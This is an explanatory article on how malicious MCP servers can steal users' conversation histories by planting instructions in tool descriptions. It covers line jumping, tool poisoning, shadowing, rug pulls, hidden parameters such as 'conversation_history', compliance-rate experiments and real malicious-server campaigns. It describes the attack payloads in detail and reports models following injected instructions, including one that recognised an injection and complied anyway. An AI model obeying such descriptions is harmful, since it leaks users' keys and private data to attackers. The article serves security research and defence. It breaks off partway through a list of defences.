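# Conversation history theft by malicious MCP servers through tool descriptions

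## How tool descriptions reach the model, and what "line jumping" means

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, introduced it in November 2024. By July 2026, developers were downloading its main software kits nearly half a billion times a month, according to the release announcement for the newest version (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Anyone can write a program that offers tools through MCP, and whoever writes the program also writes the text that describes each tool to the language model.

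The security firm Trail of Bits showed in *How MCP servers can steal your conversation history* (2025) that a malicious author can use tool descriptions to obtain a user's entire conversation. The attack builds on a weakness in how these descriptions reach the model, which the firm had described two days earlier as "line jumping".

### Hosts, servers and two messages

An MCP host is the AI application the user works in, such as Claude Desktop or the code editor Visual Studio Code. The host holds the conversation. An MCP server is a program that offers tools to the host: searching a database, say, or sending an email. The word "server" suggests a distant machine, but the developer Simon Willison (2025), in *Model Context Protocol has prompt injection security problems*, pointed out that MCP servers are usually programs people install and run on their own computers. For each server the host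 creates one MCP client, a component that looks after that connection and no other. In the example that the Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview* gives, a Visual Studio Code user who connects to a remote server and to a local file server has two clients running. (Security writers often say "client" for the whole application, which the specification calls the host.)

Two messages matter for the attack. The client sends `tools/list` to ask a server what tools it has. According to the Model Context Protocol's *Tools* page, the server's response gives each tool a name, a description in ordinary language and an input schema, which formally defines the arguments the tool accepts. A weather tool might have the name `get_weather`, a one-line description and a single text argument for the location.

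With `tools/call`, the client asks the server to run a tool. For example, to get a weather forecast, the model writes a request with "New York" as the location, the client sends it, and the server returns the forecast. The specification describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model can choose and invoke them based on the conversation, although a human should always be able to refuse a call.

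The server's author supplies everything in the `tools/list` response. The specification recommends a maximum length and a small set of permitted characters for tool names, but the description is free text. Nothing in the protocol checks that the description is accurate, or even that it describes a tool.

### Why the model reads a description

A language model works from a single stretch of text, the context window, so anything it needs to know about a tool has to be in that text. According to Anthropic's *Define tools* documentation, when a developer passes tool definitions to the Claude API, the API uses them to build a system prompt, the text that comes before the conversation and carries the standing instructions. Any system prompt the developer has written is included too.

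The security researcher Johann Rehberger confirmed this from outside. In Embrace The Red's *MCP*, a 2025 post on his blog, Claude Desktop at first refused to print the relevant part of its system prompt, but did so after some coaxing. That part contained the descriptions and parameter names that an MCP server had sent in response to `tools/list`.

This makes tool descriptions well suited to prompt injection, in which a model follows text from an untrusted source as if its user or developer had written it. Models can't reliably tell such text from real instructions. Willison wrote that they will trust anything that can send them "convincing sounding tokens". Rehberger demonstrated this with a harmless tool that returns a message of the day. In its description, he added an instruction to tell a joke about compromised AI systems in a pirate's voice and then not to call the tool. Claude followed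 the instruction, and the tool never ran. He also showed that a tool definition could steer the answer to "What is 1+1?" in Claude Desktop, GitHub Copilot and Cursor, an AI code editor.

Neither Rehberger nor Willison blames MCP alone for this. Embrace The Red includes a similar demonstration with ChatGPT's older system for outside tools, where a message in the interface description also controlled the reply. But MCP makes it easy to add tools from many strangers at once. A host combines the tools of every connected server into one registry for the model, so one server's description can be in the context window while the model uses another server's tools.

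Trail of Bits wrote in April 2025 that descriptions enter the context window as soon as the host connects to the server. Simple hosts still work this way, and the Model Context Protocol's *Client best practices* page calls it perfectly reasonable for a handful of tools. Hosts with many tools now often wait to load descriptions until the model needs them. With Anthropic's *Tool search*, which is on by default in the company's kit for building agents, the model starts with only a summary of the available tools. It searches when it needs a tool, and the kit loads up to five of the best matches. GitHub's *Tool search* works similarly in the command-line version of Copilot once the number of tools passes a threshold, but Copilot loads everything up front for models that don't support the feature.

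Deferred loading reduces exposure because the model never sees the full description of a malicious tool that no search returns. But the search in Anthropic's kit matches on names and descriptions, and the attacker writes both. When a search does return the tool, its description still reaches the model before the model calls the tool, which is all that line jumping requires.

### What the host keeps and what the model writes

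MCP's designers considered that servers might read conversations. The protocol's official architecture page includes the design principle that servers should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into other servers. Each server should receive only the context it needs, and the full history should stay with the host. This principle was already in the March 2025 revision, which is copied on uithub (2025), so it was in force when Trail of Bits published its posts. It is also in the newest revision, dated 28 July 2026 (Model Context Protocol, *Architecture*).

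The principle applies to what the host sends automatically. A `tools/call` request does not automatically include the transcript, so in the weather example the server receives "New York" but no information about the trip, the budget or the divorce that prompted the question.

The model, however, has read the transcript and writes the tool call's arguments. If the schema specifies text, a host that checks an argument against it will accept either a city name or everything the user has typed. The server's author also writes the schema and can include a text field large enough to hold the history. The full history can therefore leave in an ordinary tool call even though the host has kept to the principle.

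The Model Context Protocol's *Specification* (2025) evidently recognizes this route. It advises clients to show users a tool's inputs before calling the server, to prevent "malicious or accidental data exfiltration", and requires hosts to obtain consent before they expose user data to a server. But it concedes that MCP cannot enforce its security principles at the protocol level, and leaves enforcement to whoever builds the host. The July 2026 revision did not change that. Its release announcement covers caching for tool lists, stricter authorization and a redesign that removes sessions, but no measure against instructions in tool descriptions.

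Clients must treat a tool's "annotations", optional properties describing its behaviour, as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. Extending this rule to descriptions would be awkward. A model that cannot see a tool's description will have trouble using the tool, so the host has to pass the description on even if it distrusts the text.

### The post of 21 April 2025

Trail of Bits' *Jumping the line*, published on 21 April 2025, was the first article in the firm's series on MCP security. It defines line jumping as a vulnerability that lets a malicious server attack before any tool is invoked, and compares this to an intruder passing a security checkpoint before the guards are at their posts.

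For the demonstration, the firm wrote a description for a tool that supposedly retrieves details of the user's workstation. Most of the description is a cover story in which the user runs an obscure operating system nearly identical to Linux, except that every command needs a certain prefix. Each part of the prefix has an innocent explanation, but the prefix is really a Linux command that makes the user's home directory readable and writable by every account on the machine. After the cover story, the firm instructs the model to add the prefix without mentioning it and to treat the tool as a requirement for audits and legal compliance.

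The description ends with two groups of sample questions. The model should call the tool for the first group, but for the second, which includes a question about how much disk space is left, it should apply the instructions without calling the tool. The second group demonstrates line jumping. When the user asks about disk space, the model adds the harmful prefix to the usual command and a different, legitimate tool runs it, so the attacker's server does nothing after it answers `tools/list`.

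Trail of Bits reported that the client applications and models it tested follow the malicious instruction. It named only one of them, Claude Desktop, and did not report the number of trials or the success rate. The post also mentions the coding tools Cursor, Cline and Windsurf, but as examples of software that lets users turn off approval for commands. The post is good evidence that the attack can work, but provides little information about how often it would.

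Trail of Bits drew two conclusions from this about MCP's defences. One concerns invocation controls, which require hosts to get the user's explicit consent before invoking any tool. The firm argued that malicious servers "completely bypass" this protection, because the description changes the model's behaviour before there is anything to consent to. That is true of the attacker's own tool, which never runs, but the claim is too strong for the attack as a whole. The altered shell command is itself a tool call, so a host that follows the specification will ask the user to approve it.

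The firm anticipated this reply. It wrote that many AI coding tools let users set commands to run without approval, and that people tend to consult an AI assistant about things at the edge of their expertise, where they are poorly equipped to notice a strange prefix on a command. This argument about how people behave seems plausible, but the firm did not test it with users.

The other conclusion concerns connection isolation, meaning that each client talks to a single server and servers have no direct connection to one another. Trail of Bits observed that a malicious server can get around this by using the model as a relay. This claim is better supported, because in the demonstration text from one server changes what another server's tool receives, even though the two servers exchange no messages.

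The post also lists other attacks that line jumping would allow. A model could plant subtle weaknesses in the code it suggests, or leave out security warnings. Neither requires a tool call, since the harm is in what the user reads or fails to read. According to the post, a model could also copy the user's code to an attacker without any explicit tool invocation. This is harder to accept as stated, because the host has to act on the model's output before the code can reach an attacker, either by making a tool call or perhaps by automatically loading a link. Conversation theft faces the same constraint, and in the version that Trail of Bits published two days later, the conversation is sent through a call to the attacker's own tool.

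### Tool poisoning, three weeks earlier

Invariant Labs, which builds security software for AI agents, had published the same class of attack first. Its *MCP Security Notification* (1 April 2025) introduced the term "tool poisoning" for malicious instructions in tool descriptions that the model can see and the user normally cannot. The main example was a tool for adding two numbers, with an extra text argument, `sidenote`. The tool's description directed the model to read the user's private login key and a file of credentials and pass both in `sidenote`, while talking to the user about arithmetic. Cursor's agent followed these instructions. Cursor asked the user to confirm the call, but the dialog did not show the full input, so the user could not see the key.

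A second experiment was closer to what Trail of Bits would later call line jumping. Invariant connected Cursor to a trusted server that sends email and to a malicious server with another tool for adding numbers. The malicious tool's description gave a made-up technical reason for sending every email to the attacker's address. The agent then sent all emails there, even when the user had named a different recipient. Invariant called this "shadowing" and noted that the attack doesn't necessarily require the agent to use the malicious tool.

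Six days later, Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025) applied shadowing to private messages. The malicious server offered a fact-of-the-day tool with an innocent description for the user to approve. On its second launch, the server replaced that description with a new one, a swap Invariant calls a "rug pull". From then on, when the agent sent a WhatsApp message, it changed the recipient to the attacker's number and appended the user's message history. A long run of spaces pushed the history out of view in the confirmation dialog. The agent sent the history through the trusted WhatsApp tool and never called the malicious server's tool.

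Invariant also tried the attack without a malicious server, by sending the victim a WhatsApp message that contained the instructions. This also leaked the user's contacts, but the researchers found it slightly harder and had to adapt the wording. They hypothesized that models may give less weight to what a tool returns than to its description, which would make the description a more effective place for malicious instructions.

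Trail of Bits acknowledged in its first post that other researchers had called the vulnerability "tool poisoning", and both names cover the same class of attack. "Tool poisoning" emphasizes that the instruction is hidden in the tool description, while "line jumping" emphasizes that it takes effect before the first call to the attacker's tool, and so before the host has any reason to ask the user about that tool. A confirmation dialog that opens at a tool call is too late to keep the instruction from reaching the model, though it may still be in time to stop the conversation from being sent to the attacker.

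## The Trail of Bits demonstration, step by step

Keith Hoodlet wrote the post of 23 April 2025, and Trail of Bits published it as the second in its series. The first post had made a model add a harmful prefix to commands. In the second, Trail of Bits made the model hand over text:

1. The attacker writes an MCP server with a malicious tool description and waits for someone to install it.
2. The host connects to the server, fetches the description and puts it in the context window. The model now has an instruction to act on when a certain trigger phrase appears.
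3. The user talks to the model as usual, about anything.
4. The user types the trigger phrase, which in the firm's sample is "thank you".
5. The model writes a call to the attacker's tool with the whole conversation as its argument, and the host sends the call.
6. The attacker receives every message up to that point.

Trail of Bits chose "thank you" because it is so common. The phrase also tends to come at the end of a task, when the conversation is longest.

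In hosts that defer loading, the model reads the instruction later than step 2. According to GitHub, the command-line version of Copilot starts deferring at about 30 tools. A "thank you" has no effect until the user asks for something that makes the model look the tool up. After that, even an earlier "thank you" is enough, because the instruction in the sample description is to look for the phrase anywhere in the history.

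### What each part of the description does

The sample is around 300 words long, much of it in capital letters. It presents the tool as a spellchecker that also verifies compliance. The disguise is sensible because anyone would expect to send text to a spellchecker. The spellchecker's ordinary text field can carry the stolen data, whereas the adding tool in Invariant Labs' earlier attack needed an unexplained extra field.

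Hoodlet starts with the trigger condition: if "thank you" appears anywhere in the conversation, including in system messages and other tools' output, the model should use this tool before it answers or asks a question. To reinforce this, Hoodlet claims that the tool takes priority over all other tools and the user's own requests, with no exceptions.

The pretext is that the company needs the tool for internal audits and for compliance with SOC 2, an auditing standard, and "GRPC", a system that programs use to call one another, which has nothing to do with compliance. "GRPC" is probably a slip for GDPR, the European privacy law, which appeared in the same place in the description in the firm's first post.

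The longest part covers how much to send. Hoodlet tells the model to join all previous messages, to check that it has included the output of other tools, and to include more if it is unsure what counts as the entire conversation. He mentions tool output three times, perhaps because earlier wordings produced calls that left it out, though Trail of Bits doesn't say so.

Near its end, the tool description also requires the model to follow whatever instructions the tool returns, exactly as written. Trail of Bits does not discuss this requirement. It would let the attacker's server reply to the stolen conversation with new instructions tailored to it, such as to fetch more records from a database the user has just mentioned.

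The trigger is less precise than the firm's account suggests. The tool description itself contains the words "thank you", and the condition covers system messages "or any other content". Read literally, the condition is therefore met before the user types anything in hosts that put tool descriptions in the system prompt. A separate line tells the model to consult the tool immediately as its first step, without mentioning a trigger. The phrase also stays in the history once it appears, so a model that followed the condition literally would call the tool again at every turn. Models may well interpret the description more loosely. If they don't, the spellchecker would run on every message, which would steal more but be much easier to notice.

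Trail of Bits did not report testing the description with any of these parts removed, so it is unclear which of them affect whether the model follows the instructions.

### A worked example

The following example is a reconstruction. The tool's name, its single field and the conversation are invented, because Trail of Bits did not publish the tool's input schema or the text of an actual call.

Maya works for an online shop and has connected her host to two servers. One is legitimate and looks up orders in the shop's database. The other offers a tool called `check_spelling`, which takes one argument, `text`, and has a description like Hoodlet's.

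| Step | What enters the context window | What the attacker's server gets |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The host connects to both servers. | Both tool descriptions, including the planted instruction | A request for its list of tools |
| 2. Maya pastes in a database key and asks why her login fails. The model explains. | The key, her question and the answer | Nothing |
| 3. Maya asks which orders failed yesterday. The model queries the order server. | The query, the names and email addresses of twelve customers, and the model's summary | Nothing |
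| 4. Maya says "thank you" and asks for an apology email to those customers. | Her message | Nothing |
| 5. The model calls `check_spelling`. | The call and its argument | Everything from steps 2 to 4 |
| 6. The server replies that it found no errors, and the model drafts the email. | The reply and the draft | Nothing more |

In step 5, `text` would contain one long string with Maya's three messages, the first of which includes her key, followed by the model's answers and the order server's output. Maya never meant to give her key to any server. The order server has no connection to the spellchecker, but its customer list would be in the string too.

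The model has to write this string out itself, so it may shorten long passages or make mistakes. A long history also makes the call long and slow. The attacker may therefore not get "every message" from one call.

The planted instruction is in the context window from step 1, before the host has any call to ask Maya about, but the attacker gets none of her data until step 5. Unlike in the shell-prefix demonstration, the attacker's tool has to run for the theft to work. The conversation leaves in an argument to that tool, which the host holds before sending, so a check at that moment can still stop the theft.

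An attacker could avoid a call to the malicious tool by sending the text through a tool on a server the user trusts, as Invariant Labs did with WhatsApp, but this still requires a tool call.

### Why steal conversations instead of running commands?

Trail of Bits argued that a sophisticated attacker who can steer a model would often rather steal the user's conversations than run commands on the user's computer.

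Part of the argument is about how much work an attack takes. The most likely way to deliver a malicious server is a supply-chain attack, which means putting it on GitHub or in a server registry, or slipping a backdoor into an existing open-source project. The firm cites XZ Utils, a widely used compression package into which an attacker inserted a backdoor piece by piece over nearly two years. If one researcher notices, all that work is lost. Running commands is among the easiest attacker activities to detect, so someone who has put in that much work should use the server for something less noticeable.

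The computer may also hold little of value. The host might run under an account with few privileges, or in a container that the company deletes after each session. The attacker would then have to move through the network to find anything valuable, and risk discovery. Conversations can contain passwords, product plans and medical or financial details that users have shared. They also show how someone talks to their assistant, which helps an attacker write a convincing phishing message.

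The attacker can make the theft more selective by telling the model to look for a pattern instead of a phrase, such as a string shaped like a bank account number, a Social Security number or a secret key for Amazon's cloud service. The tool then stays inactive until valuable data appears in the conversation. Trail of Bits suggested matching the pattern to the victim, with account numbers for a bank and cloud keys for a technology company.

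This is a reasonable account of what an attacker would want, but the argument about effort applies only to some attackers. The XZ Utils attack took a lot of effort because the attacker had to win the trust of an established project. Publishing a new MCP server under a new name takes far less, and the attacker loses less if the server is exposed. A trigger also hides only the theft. Anyone who connects to the server can read the instruction in its tool list, even if the trigger never fires, and a researcher who reads a description like Hoodlet's is unlikely to think it belongs to a spellchecker.

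### The objection that a server is already untrusted code

Some programmers were unimpressed by this class of attack. In an April 2025 discussion of the article *The "S" in MCP Stands for Security* on the forum Hacker News, a user named anaisbetts objected that a server already runs code with the user's permissions, so it can read the user's private login keys without tricking a model into doing it. On this view, a malicious tool description gives an attacker no access beyond what the installed server already has.

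For a local server without a sandbox, this is largely correct. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* warns that a malicious local server can execute any command with the client's privileges. A week after the post on conversation theft, Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (30 April 2025) reported that Cursor and Windsurf save conversation logs in files that every account on the machine can read. A malicious program that runs as the user could open those files even if the permissions were stricter. It would get old conversations as well as new ones, without needing a trigger phrase or the model's help.

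A remote server, by contrast, runs none of its code on the user's machine. The user adds it by entering a web address, and it can't read local files or logs, so it gets only what the host sends. Another user in the same discussion, jstanley, gave the example of a weather tool from some random company. You would know you had given the AI access to your key, but you might not realize you had also given the key to the weather company. In Maya's case, a remote spellchecker could get the customer list only through what the host sends. OpenAI now also warns developers that a malicious remote server can extract sensitive data from anything that enters the model's context.

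Remote servers are also harder to inspect. In a separate Hacker News discussion, one user pointed out that you can in principle audit a local program line by line and decide when to update it, but you can't do either with code on someone else's machine. Schneider's *Why MCP security is different* notes that a remote operator can change tool descriptions at any time, while a local package's descriptions change only when the user installs an update.

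Another reply in that discussion was that web browsers have dealt with untrusted servers for years. However, browsers keep one site from reading another site's pages, while a model reads every server's text in the same context window with no comparable separation.

Sandboxing can keep a local server away from the user's files, as a remote server already is, but the host still sends it the conversation in step 5. The sandbox prevents the theft only if it also stops the server from sending data out, and many useful tools need a network connection.

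So the objection is weaker now than it was in April 2025, when most MCP servers were programs on the user's own computer. People can now add remote servers by pasting in an address, even on Claude's free plan.

### How much could one server collect?

Trail of Bits wrote that a single malicious server could harvest "weeks or months of conversations" if it stays installed, and repeated the claim in a later overview of its research, *Model Context Protocol*. The server would collect these conversations over time, rather than getting months of past chats from one "thank you".

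Each tool call can send only what is in the context window, normally the current conversation. Suppose Maya has forty conversations in the month after she installs the spellchecker, and says "thank you" in fifteen of them. The attacker gets at most those fifteen, each up to the last time the tool ran. The attacker can't get conversations from before the installation unless she reopens one or her host brings stored memories of them into new chats.

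Some hosts also compact older messages when a long conversation fills the context window, so a later tool call can send only the shortened version. In Anthropic's kit for building agents, compaction can also remove tool definitions that the model found by searching, which leaves the planted instruction out of the context until another search restores it.

An attacker could therefore collect conversations for weeks or months, but only through many separate thefts. Each theft requires the trigger to appear, the model to follow the malicious instructions and the host to send the tool call, and each gives the user another chance to notice.

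The mechanism is plausible at every step, and nothing in MCP prevents it, but the post alone doesn't establish how often the sample description works or which models would refuse it. Trail of Bits called the attack a demonstration but named no model or host application for it, and gave no number of trials or success rate. Its first post had at least named Claude Desktop.

### The posts of 29 and 30 April

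Trail of Bits published the third post, *Deceiving users with ANSI terminal codes in MCP*, on 29 April. The firm tested version 0.2.76 of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool for the command line. Terminals use character sequences called ANSI escape codes to colour text or move the cursor. Trail of Bits found that Claude Code did not filter these codes out of tool descriptions or tool output, so a server could send text that the model reads and the user can't see.

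In the main example, a tool returned a routine summary of the user's computers. One sentence in the middle was in white text, which is hidden on a white background but visible on a dark terminal. It said that Windows machines must download Python packages from a particular address. The model then recommended that address, where an attacker could supply malicious packages. The firm also described moving the cursor back to overwrite the instruction with harmless text, clearing the screen, and making a link lead to a different address from the one it displays.

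The hidden sentence in this example is in the tool's output, so the model has to call the tool before the trick works. Putting the same codes in a tool description would help with conversation theft, because even a careful user who reviews the description in a terminal could miss the trigger. Trail of Bits argued that an attacker who targets Claude Code, and therefore knows the victim is a developer, would almost always do better to use the codes to plant a backdoor in the victim's software. An attacker who steals conversations is less sure what they will contain.

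Trail of Bits reported in its fourth post that many MCP tools store long-lived keys for other services in unencrypted files, often with permissions that let any account on the machine read them. This problem comes more from ordinary carelessness than from MCP's design. The post's examples included official servers for GitLab, Postgres and Google Maps.

It relates to conversation theft because users also give keys to a server by typing them into the chat and relying on the model to pass them on. Trail of Bits named Superargs, a program that wraps other MCP servers, as explicitly built to work this way. A community-made server for the design tool Figma also lets users set their access token through a tool call. In both cases the key is in the context window, where a trigger that matches the format of a key would detect it. Maya's pasted database key is therefore realistic, although Trail of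 Bits gave only examples and did not estimate how many users do this.

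## What later experiments and field reports show

Researchers have tested parts of the Trail of Bits attack, and security firms have reported what criminals do with malicious MCP servers. None of the experiments below repeats the full attack, in which a trigger phrase late in a long conversation makes the model send the whole conversation.

### Asking for the history by name

Three weeks after the Trail of Bits post, the security firm HiddenLayer published a simpler way to get the same data. In *Exploiting MCP Tool Parameters*, Pearcy (2025) wrote a tool that adds two numbers and described it as exactly that. The tool also had an unexplained parameter called `conversation_history`. When Claude Desktop called the tool to do a sum, the model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, filled in that parameter with the conversation so far. A line of code in the tool then sent it to an outside web address.

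With this method, the spellchecker in Maya's example wouldn't need a trigger phrase or 300 words of threats about compliance. It would receive the conversation history whenever she asked for a spelling check. If her host showed a confirmation dialog, she would be expecting it, and would have to read the call's arguments to notice anything wrong.

Pearcy tried other names. `tool_call_history` produced only the adding tool's own earlier calls. Pearcy then used `every_single_previous_tool_call_output_for_every_type_of_tool` to get results from every server's tools, and a matching name to get the inputs. A model might not count tool output as part of the conversation unless told to explicitly, as in Hoodlet's description.

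A filter that looks for suspicious instructions would find almost nothing here, because the description accurately describes the sum and the only other text is a parameter name. The filter could flag that name, which would catch Pearcy's sample. But an attacker could try a vaguer name such as `context`, and a legitimate tool that transfers customers to human support might well ask for the conversation history by name. Pearcy suggested that hosts refuse to run tools with unused parameters. That would be hard to enforce, since a host sees a tool's schema but, for a remote server, never sees the code. The rule would also miss Pearcy's own exfiltration example, in which the tool uses the parameter to send the history away.

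One test also showed that refusing a tool call can trigger another action. Pearcy added a line to the tool description telling the model to write a file if the user declined the call to compute the sum. When Pearcy declined, Claude used another server's tool to write the file without asking for permission.

These demonstrations show that the method can work on one host with one model, which is now old. Pearcy gave no success rate and warned that responses varied and that the method took perseverance.

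Two weeks later, McCauley, Kan and Bonner (2025), in *Beyond MCP*, extended HiddenLayer's work to more models. They got GPT-4o, two of Alibaba's Qwen models and DeepSeek V3 to fill in a field called `system_prompt` with their actual system prompts, and also succeeded in the Claude and ChatGPT desktop apps and in Cursor. However, they typed a fake function into their own message instead of connecting a malicious server, and they didn't try to get the conversation history. Their results make it more likely that Pearcy's finding reflects a general tendency to fill in whatever a field's name describes, but they don't show that these models would send the whole conversation to a malicious server.

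*Retrieving conversation history*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, describes a failed attempt to get the full conversation. The developer Alokai wanted to use it in a ChatGPT app's widget, the part of the app that appears inside the chat. Alokai added a `conversationHistory` field to a tool's schema, much as Pearcy had done, but ChatGPT passed only the last message, however Alokai worded the prompt.

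This is one undated anecdote, and Alokai didn't name the model or post the wording. But Alokai wanted the history and kept trying to get it, so the anecdote is some evidence that a suggestive field name isn't always enough. OpenAI may have trained or instructed the model to send tools as little data as possible, or the model may have interpreted the field differently.

### How often models comply

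*Log-To-Leak* (Hu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring a rate for conversation theft. The attacker runs a server with a tool called `save_logs` and plants an instruction in the description of another tool on the same server, telling the model to log everything through `save_logs` before it replies to the user. A complete log contains the user's request, the name of the legitimate server that handled it, that server's response and the model's answer.

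The researchers ran 555 requests through five legitimate servers, including GitHub's and PayPal's, and tried five wordings of the instruction. They counted a success only when the model made the logging call after its last legitimate call and just before its reply. For successful calls, they also checked how many of the four fields the model filled in correctly.

| Model | Made the logging call (range across servers) | Fields correct when it did |
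|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 63–86% | 82–95% |
| GPT-5 (three servers) | 100% | 94–96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 96–100% | 77–86% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85–95% | 80–94% |

GPT-5 scored zero on the other two servers, but only because it never wrote a correctly formatted tool call there, even for the user's own task. Those scores don't measure its resistance to the attack.

Most users would have had little reason to suspect anything from the results. In 16 of the 18 working combinations of model and server, the model's task completion rate changed by less than seven percentage points. The exception was GPT-5, whose completion rate on GitHub tasks fell from 72% to 51%, a drop users might notice.

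Hu and colleagues also tested the instruction with parts removed, which Trail of Bits had not done. With GPT-4o on GitHub tasks, a bare order to use the logging tool worked at most 12% of the time. The best full version, which also said when to log, gave a reason such as compliance and insisted that the step was mandatory, worked 67% of the time. Leaving out the timing lowered the best result the most, to 34%. Hoodlet's spellchecker description has all of these parts, so its SOC 2 story and capital letters probably do help with a model like GPT-4o. Claude Sonnet 4 hardly needed them, since it followed simpler instructions, written without the template, at least 98.9% of the time on every server.

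Each test consisted of a single request, so the four fields cover nearly everything in it except the output of earlier tool calls. The tests therefore don't show whether a model would remember a trigger phrase for twenty turns or copy out an hour of chat. The accuracy figures also overstate how exactly the models copied the text, because the researchers counted the two longer fields as correct if the wording was similar enough. If models make mistakes with one exchange, a copy of a long history will probably have gaps, though it could still contain Maya's database key.

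The team also tried the attack in two real products, Cursor with GPT-5.1 and Claude Desktop with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the logging call went through in both. They tested one configuration of each, so these results are demonstrations and don't add to the measured rates.

*Lateral Data Exfiltration in MCP*, a paper from the machine learning conference ICML 2026, reports a similar attack in which a compromised server offers a covert logging tool while the agent works with other servers. The agents called the tool in 90.7% of 360 interactions, and it captured every banking operation that went through another server. This rate is hard to compare with Log-To-Leak's because the abstract doesn't name the models or say how much of the conversation each call contained. The paper concludes that the least secure server limits the confidentiality of everything an agent can read. *Trivial Trojans* (2025)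 had already demonstrated this kind of theft with a weather server that took bank balances from a banking server through the model.

An attacker might also prefer to take only selected facts from a conversation. *SOPE*, also from ICML 2026, describes a method for turning ordinary servers into malicious ones that ask only for private details suited to the tool's purpose. *SOPE* converted 324 real servers and ran 27,216 tests on seven agents. The abstract describes the attack as highly effective against nine defences but gives no success rate. Because the attack doesn't request the whole conversation, its success is weak evidence of whether a model would send a full transcript.

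*MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (Shaikh and Montaruli, 2026) reports another experiment, on tool poisoning in general. The researchers put a secret in a file and connected agents to a legitimate server and a malicious one. In a typical scenario, a tool description on the malicious server contains an instruction to read the file and send its contents to the attacker's address. They tried 45 scenarios with 18 models and 12 frameworks, the software kits that developers use to build agents. The attack succeeded in 22.9% of valid runs.

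Only 255 runs, under 3% of the valid ones, delivered the secret to the researchers' collection server. Most of the other successes were calls that named the attacker's address, and about half of all successes went to tools that Shaikh and Montaruli had built on the malicious server to return a dummy reply. In a real conversation theft, a call to the attacker's own tool would be enough. So 3% probably understates that risk, but the 22.9% success rate may overstate it, because a call could count as a success without containing the secret.

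The choice of framework made little difference. The attack succeeded between 23% and 26% of the time in nine of the twelve frameworks, and none had a deliberate check on tool descriptions. The choice of model mattered far more. The attack succeeded in 2 of 465 valid runs with Claude Fable 5, 8 of 530 with Claude Opus 4.8, 12.4% with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and about half with Amazon's Nova Pro. Opus 4.8 explicitly refused 223 times, citing the poisoned description. Claude Sonnet 5 also did well overall, but in four of its ten failures it identified the prompt injection and then carried out the instruction anyway.

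In the earlier *MCP Security Bench (MSB)*, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that stronger models were more vulnerable because they are better at using tools and following instructions. Shaikh and Montaruli's results only partly fit this pattern. The large Mistral model did worse than the small one, but the newer generation of Claude models did much better than the one before.

Shaikh and Montaruli ran their tests in July 2026, so their results cover the newest models in any of these experiments. But every test was a single turn, and the scenarios came largely from published attacks. Shaikh and Montaruli acknowledge that some models may have done well because they had seen similar attacks in training. Models could also have seen the Trail of Bits description in training, since it has been public since April 2025.

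### What attackers have done

People have installed malicious MCP servers. In September 2025, security researchers exposed postmark-mcp, a counterfeit package named after an email delivery service. It gained users as a working tool before an update made it secretly copy outgoing emails, according to *Deadbugz*, a report for Pillar Security (Fogel, 2026). The server's code did the copying, so the attacker didn't need to manipulate a model.

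Other attackers have relied on code too. Koi's *MCP malware wave continues* describes a second malicious server, found within a week of the first, that gave the attacker remote control of the user's machine. In November 2026 the security firm Apiiro reported fake servers for checking points on two cryptocurrency exchanges. According to ThreatRoundup's *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Rob You* (2026), these servers install malware as soon as the host starts them, before any tool call and without prompt injection. The malware includes a clipboard hijacker, and the wallets connected to it have received about $49,900 since February.

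These cases support the objection from Hacker News that an attacker whose code already runs on your machine has no need to trick your model. A worm called SANDWORM_MODE fits that view less well. According to SC Media's *SANDWORM_MODE*, it spread through 19 packages with names resembling popular ones and stole keys directly. It also installed a rogue MCP server for Claude Code, Cursor and other coding tools, and SecurityWeek reported that this server relied on prompt injection to get data out. The worm's creators apparently thought tricking the model was useful even when their code was already on the machine.

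The campaign in Fogel's report is closer to the Trail of Bits attack. On 10 August 2026, one GitHub account submitted 23 pull requests, or proposed changes, to other people's software projects within 74 minutes. Seventeen of them would have added a remote MCP server called `productivity-suite`, which offered to format and summarize text. Such tools give people a reason to send text to a server run by someone they don't know.

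The `productivity-suite` server behaves normally for the first three tool calls. It then changes its tool descriptions, adding instructions for the model to look for login keys, cloud credentials and command history, and to hide this from the user. A researcher who makes only one or two test calls therefore sees harmless text, whereas anyone who connects to Hoodlet's version of the server can read the planted instruction immediately.

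When Fogel reviewed the pull requests, the projects had closed 19, left four open, and merged none. He reported no victims. The campaign shows that someone has tried to use poisoned descriptions outside the laboratory, but the attacker sought credentials and did not request the conversation.

None of these reports identifies anyone whose conversation history was stolen through a tool description. This is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because the theft looks like an ordinary tool call, and a victim who didn't read the call's arguments would not know to report it.

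Past conversations can be at risk too if the host has a memory feature. In July 2026, Willison (2026) described an attack in which the researcher Ayush Paul got Claude to reveal a user's name, home city and employer. Paul used Claude's tool for fetching web pages, with no malicious MCP server. Anthropic has since stopped that tool from following links in the pages it fetches. Claude could access facts from old chats in a new one, so an attacker could also request them through a tool description, although Paul didn't test that.

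### Where the evidence agrees and clashes

Both the demonstrations and the logging experiments show that a model may copy what it has read into a tool call because a third-party tool requested it, but how readily this happened varied. Pearcy got the conversation history with a field name, while Alokai asked openly and got one message. The tests used different products and probably different models, so we can't tell which result is typical.

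Claude Sonnet 4 made the logging call nearly every time in Hu and colleagues' tests, while Shaikh and Montaruli's attacks almost never succeeded against the newest Claude models. Better training may well explain part of this difference, but the two teams also asked the models to do different things. GPT-OSS-120B, the only model for which both teams measured a success rate, made the logging call in 85–95% of Hu and colleagues' runs, while Shaikh and Montaruli's broader set of attacks succeeded against it in only 38%.

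Some of that gap is due to weak attacks in the broader set, such as instructions in invisible characters, which never worked on any model. I suspect the type of request matters too.

The low rates for the newest models may not apply to a spellchecker that asks for the conversation. Its request is closer to logging an exchange, which looks routine for office software, than to reading a file of secrets and sending it to an unfamiliar address, which looks like theft. Testing Hoodlet's description and Pearcy's parameter on current models, in conversations of realistic length, would resolve much of this uncertainty.

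## Which defences would stop the theft, and at what point

Trail of Bits ended its post on conversation theft with four recommendations:

1. Connect only to servers from trusted sources, and read all tool descriptions before letting them into the model's context.
2. Use guardrails, programs that scan text for prompt injection, to filter out suspicious descriptions and "potentially harmful invocation patterns".
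3. Use trust on first use, which means recording a server's tools when you first accept them and alerting someone if a tool is added or a description changes.
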